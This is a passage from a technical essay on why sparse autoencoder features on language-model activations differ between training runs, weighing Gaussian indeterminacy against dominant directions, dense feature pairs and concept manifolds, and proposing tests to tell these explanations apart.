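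The experiment shows that this pattern can arise without any Gaussian source. Each direction is present in 8 per cent of the activations and absent from the rest, which gives it an excess kurtosis of about 7.6. The theorem on columns doesn't apply exactly, because drawing precisely eight directions makes the sources slightly dependent. But Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the missing directions from the data. They selected activations in which only one unstable feature was active, subtracted everything the SAE attributed to other features, and grouped the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the learned features had been, and a Gaussian part would not have produced such clusters.

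The recovery was incomplete and required knowing the number of directions in the plane. When Gerasimov and colleagues put the cluster centres into the dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction did not improve.

A rough count shows why the SAE gains so little from the true directions. Any point in the plane can be reconstructed from two active features if a few features are spread around it. If the eight directions are drawn evenly and without repetition, two or more of them lie in the plane in about 50 per cent of the activations, and the arbitrary features need no more active entries than the true ones. In another 16 per cent, none lies in the plane, so neither set needs an active entry for it. The true directions save an entry only in the remaining third, where exactly one lies in the plane.

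Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the low match rate either. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees, so any set of features that can rebuild the plane would match at least half of all directions in it. A rate of one quarter suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane.

Comparisons between types of SAE also implicate the training method. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several types on the same GPT-2 activations.

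| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained (%) | Unstable (%) | Stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 11.8 | 49.9 |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 90.2 | 3.8 | 60.2 |
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |

Any Gaussian part is the same in all four rows, so it cannot by itself explain the differences. The ReLU result is the most striking but the least conclusive, because that SAE leaves more variance unexplained, and that unexplained variance might include a Gaussian part. The JumpReLU SAE and the second TopK SAE explain the same share of the variance, but the JumpReLU SAE has a third as many unstable features.

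Another experiment counts mildly against a Gaussian explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the TopK loss to weight errors as if the data were whitened. In a Gaussian part of the data, this removes the differences in variance that could have favoured the principal axes, so the features there should not become more stable. Instability fell, but the SAEs also reconstructed the activations much less well and may have used their features outside the Gaussian part.

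Changes to the architecture can also make features more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) links each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which increased agreement between runs on Gemma 2 2B. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) improved stability partly by allowing negative feature values. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs with unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and feature values, up to order and sign. Unlike identifiability in ICA, this property depends on the training method as well as the data.

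Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable feature values. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (2, 1) equals 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) and also (1, 0) + (1, 1). Both sums use two features, so two runs with identical dictionaries could still activate different features for this point.

### One dominant direction, rebuilt in many ways

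In many language models, a few coordinates of the activation take enormous values at certain tokens. The first principal component can therefore account for most of the variance, up to 99.9 per cent in the middle layers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction makes the apparently most important features the least reproducible. They ranked each feature by how much the model's prediction error rose when they removed it from the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

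Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. An SAE can use the two features

d₊ = v cos θ + u sin θ and d₋ = v cos θ − u sin θ.

Any positive multiple av of the dominant direction is then

av = (a / (2 cos θ)) (d₊ + d₋),

because the two components along u cancel. Another run can do the same with a different perpendicular direction u′. If u′ is also perpendicular to u and θ is 60 degrees, the features of the two runs have a cosine of only 0.25, so none of them match. Both runs nevertheless rebuild the same line without error.

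Gaussian indeterminacy cannot be the cause here, because a line has no rotations and the construction works for any distribution of a. The features differ in the components that cancel.

The aligned feature v needs a value of a, whereas the pair needs values that sum to a / cos θ, which is 2a at 60 degrees. A penalty on the sum of the values should therefore favour aligned features. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent. Since the activations were the same, the instability came from the original objective.

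Across the whole dictionary, the same penalty raised the shared proportion only from 45.8 to 57.3 per cent. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 per cent, but sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 per cent. Most of the instability therefore has some other cause, and Gaussian indeterminacy could still be part of it.

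Their measurements also show why claims about reproducible subspaces need a random baseline. In GPT-2, the subspaces spanned by the features most aligned with the dominant direction had an average squared cosine of 0.68 between two runs, but random subspaces of the same size, 455 dimensions, would give 0.59. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the subspaces had 141 of 3,584 dimensions, and their agreement of 0.36 was far above the random value of 0.04.

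### Dense features in opposite pairs

A Gaussian source with mean zero is positive half the time and rarely close to zero. An SAE with non-negative feature values could represent it by two opposite features, each active on up to half of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found pairs like this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Many of the features they call dense, meaning active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions.

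Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are a by-product of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by as many non-dense features, dense features still appeared. Both results held for two dictionary sizes. The activations themselves therefore contain a subspace that gives rise to dense features.

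This experiment identifies a subspace but not the directions inside it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the dense features may span the model's true dense representations without aligning with them. Because dense features are so often active together, combinations of them work just as well for reconstruction. We would see this whether the subspace were Gaussian or contained dense non-Gaussian signals. Sun and colleagues linked some dense features to a token's position in the text or to the first letter of the next token, but left more than half unexplained.

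The opposite pairs do not help to decide whether the instability comes from Gaussian sources. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the best dictionary for data that vary along a single line, under an objective that combines reconstruction error with an ℓ1 penalty. This dictionary needs at most two features, and if there are two, they point in opposite directions. When the penalty is small, a variable gets one feature if it sits at its minimum at least half the time, and a pair otherwise. This holds for any distribution along the line, so a uniform or Laplace source would produce a pair just as a Gaussian one would.

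### Concepts with several dimensions

The activations for some concepts seem to lie on a curved shape. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that such shapes may explain why features differ between runs. A circle lies in a plane, and many pairs of directions span that plane equally well. Alternatively, an SAE may cover the circle with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it, and the stretches can begin anywhere.

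Bhalla and colleagues' own SAEs on Llama mostly did something in between. The SAEs needed many more features than one of these shapes has dimensions to reconstruct it well, and the features overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues suggest the link to instability as an interpretation of earlier findings.

This explanation also predicts a shared subspace with different directions, as a Gaussian part would, but the distribution is far from Gaussian. If points are spread evenly around a circle, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of −1.5. The coordinates are also dependent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Such a plane is one of the irreducible blocks described earlier, so ICA could not find a meaningful pair of directions in it either. The ambiguity is a property of the distribution, as with Gaussian sources, but the plane belongs to the non-Gaussian subspace.

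### How to test the unstable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues did not test whether activations inside the unstable subspace are Gaussian, and none of the other experiments described here show whether they are. Existing methods could test this.

The test would start from the subspace V spanned by the leading decoder directions of the unstable features. Decoder directions resemble mixing columns, so we have to convert V into read-out directions before projecting the activations. If V is the Gaussian subspace, the read-out directions in Σ⁻¹V, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, cancel all the non-Gaussian signals. In whitened coordinates, we can project directly onto the whitened version of V.

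The main comparison would train SAEs on partly artificial data. For each whitened activation, we would keep the component outside V, replace the coordinates inside V with new standard Gaussian samples, and undo the whitening. This preserves the covariance. If the component inside V was already Gaussian and independent of the rest, it also preserves the entire distribution, so SAEs trained on the altered data should reconstruct it as well as before and have as many unstable features. A second set of SAEs, trained on completely Gaussian data with the same covariance, would show how much instability and subspace agreement the covariance alone can produce.

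We would then run ICA inside the subspace on two separate halves of the documents. If both halves give the same directions, and the projections of new documents onto them are clearly non-Gaussian, then the distribution contains information that SAE training missed. We would set the threshold for non-Gaussianity by running the same search on Gaussian data. With 450 dimensions, a search based on kurtosis needs many more than 450² (about 200,000) independent observations to avoid false directions.

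Lengths provide a further check. If a part with r dimensions is Gaussian, the squared length of the whitened projection onto it follows a chi-squared distribution with mean r and variance 2r. For r = 450, most squared lengths should fall between about 390 and 510. Points spread evenly around a circle would instead all have the same length.

| What the subspace contains | SAEs after the Gaussian replacement | ICA on two halves of the documents | Squared lengths |
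|---|---|---|---|
| Only Gaussian sources | Same behaviour | Different directions | Chi-squared |
| Independent non-Gaussian sources | Different behaviour | Same directions, with enough data | Usually not chi-squared |
| A concept with several dimensions | Different behaviour | Possibly different directions | Usually not chi-squared |
| Very many weak non-Gaussian features | Nearly the same behaviour | Mostly different directions | Close to chi-squared |

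The first and last rows would be hard to tell apart, but the last seems more likely. A Gaussian part would be independent of the non-Gaussian signals, which presumably include the identity of the current token. Its features would then fire on unrelated words, whereas many unstable features seem to respond to particular word fragments. This is weak evidence at best, because automatic descriptions of features can sound convincing even for random networks.

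The rarity of the unstable features is not evidence for or against Gaussian indeterminacy. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 2.91 about 0.18 per cent of the time, so an SAE that sets smaller values to zero could turn a Gaussian read-out into an equally rare feature.

### Directions fixed by weights and interventions

The rotation argument concerns the distribution of activations alone, but a network also has weights, which we can inspect. Suppose two Gaussian sources form a white vector x in a plane, and a neuron in the next layer computes

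y = max(0, w·x)

for some vector w of length one. Rotating x leaves its own distribution unchanged, but changes how it relates to y. By Stein's identity, E[xy] = w/2, so even without access to the weights, we could find w by recording x and y together.

If the next layer computed only linear combinations of x, its weights could absorb any rotation, and no pair of directions would stand out. But a neuron that sets negative values to zero is nonlinear, which makes its read-out direction special. Weights can also identify mixing columns, because an earlier neuron adds its output to the residual stream along a fixed vector. But thousands of neurons may read from or write to the same plane, each along a different direction, in which case the weights provide many meaningful directions but no unique pair of axes.

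The neuron's output depends entirely on w·x, even though w·x is exactly Gaussian. A direction with a Gaussian histogram can therefore still affect the model's output, because the histogram only shows how often values occur, and their effect depends on the later layers.

Sun and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 2B that depends on the weights. The model's last matrix, which converts activations into scores for the next token, barely responds to some directions. Few features read from the ten directions with the weakest response, but 75 per cent of those that do are dense. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of such features, the model's predictions became more confident, apparently because a normalisation step divides the activation by its size. A large component in a direction that hardly affects the scores makes the activation larger, so the division shrinks everything else. When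 they held the divisor fixed, the effect became much smaller.

Interventions can also show what a direction does in context. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues pushed activations towards one or the other feature of a dense pair and asked a second language model which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that worked best, 2 to 5 per cent of the judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. These directions seem to influence what the model writes about, but their meaning changes from one text to the next.

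A large effect does not prove that a feature is a natural unit, since Delisle and Tan found features that were important but not reproducible. They removed only the part of each top feature that is perpendicular to the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature. The damage probably came from disrupting the way features cancel each other out, which is a product of the dictionary. Interventions that add a chosen vector to the original activation avoid this problem because they do not involve the SAE's reconstruction.

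We could look for preferred axes in an unstable subspace by adding vectors of equal length in many directions within it and measuring how the model's output changes. If some directions have much stronger or more specific effects than others, and do so consistently across different texts, they are candidates for a basis that activation statistics cannot identify. If the effects vary smoothly from one direction to the next, the model may have no preferred axes there. Bhalla and colleagues observed similarly smooth changes when they moved activations from one day of the week towards the next.
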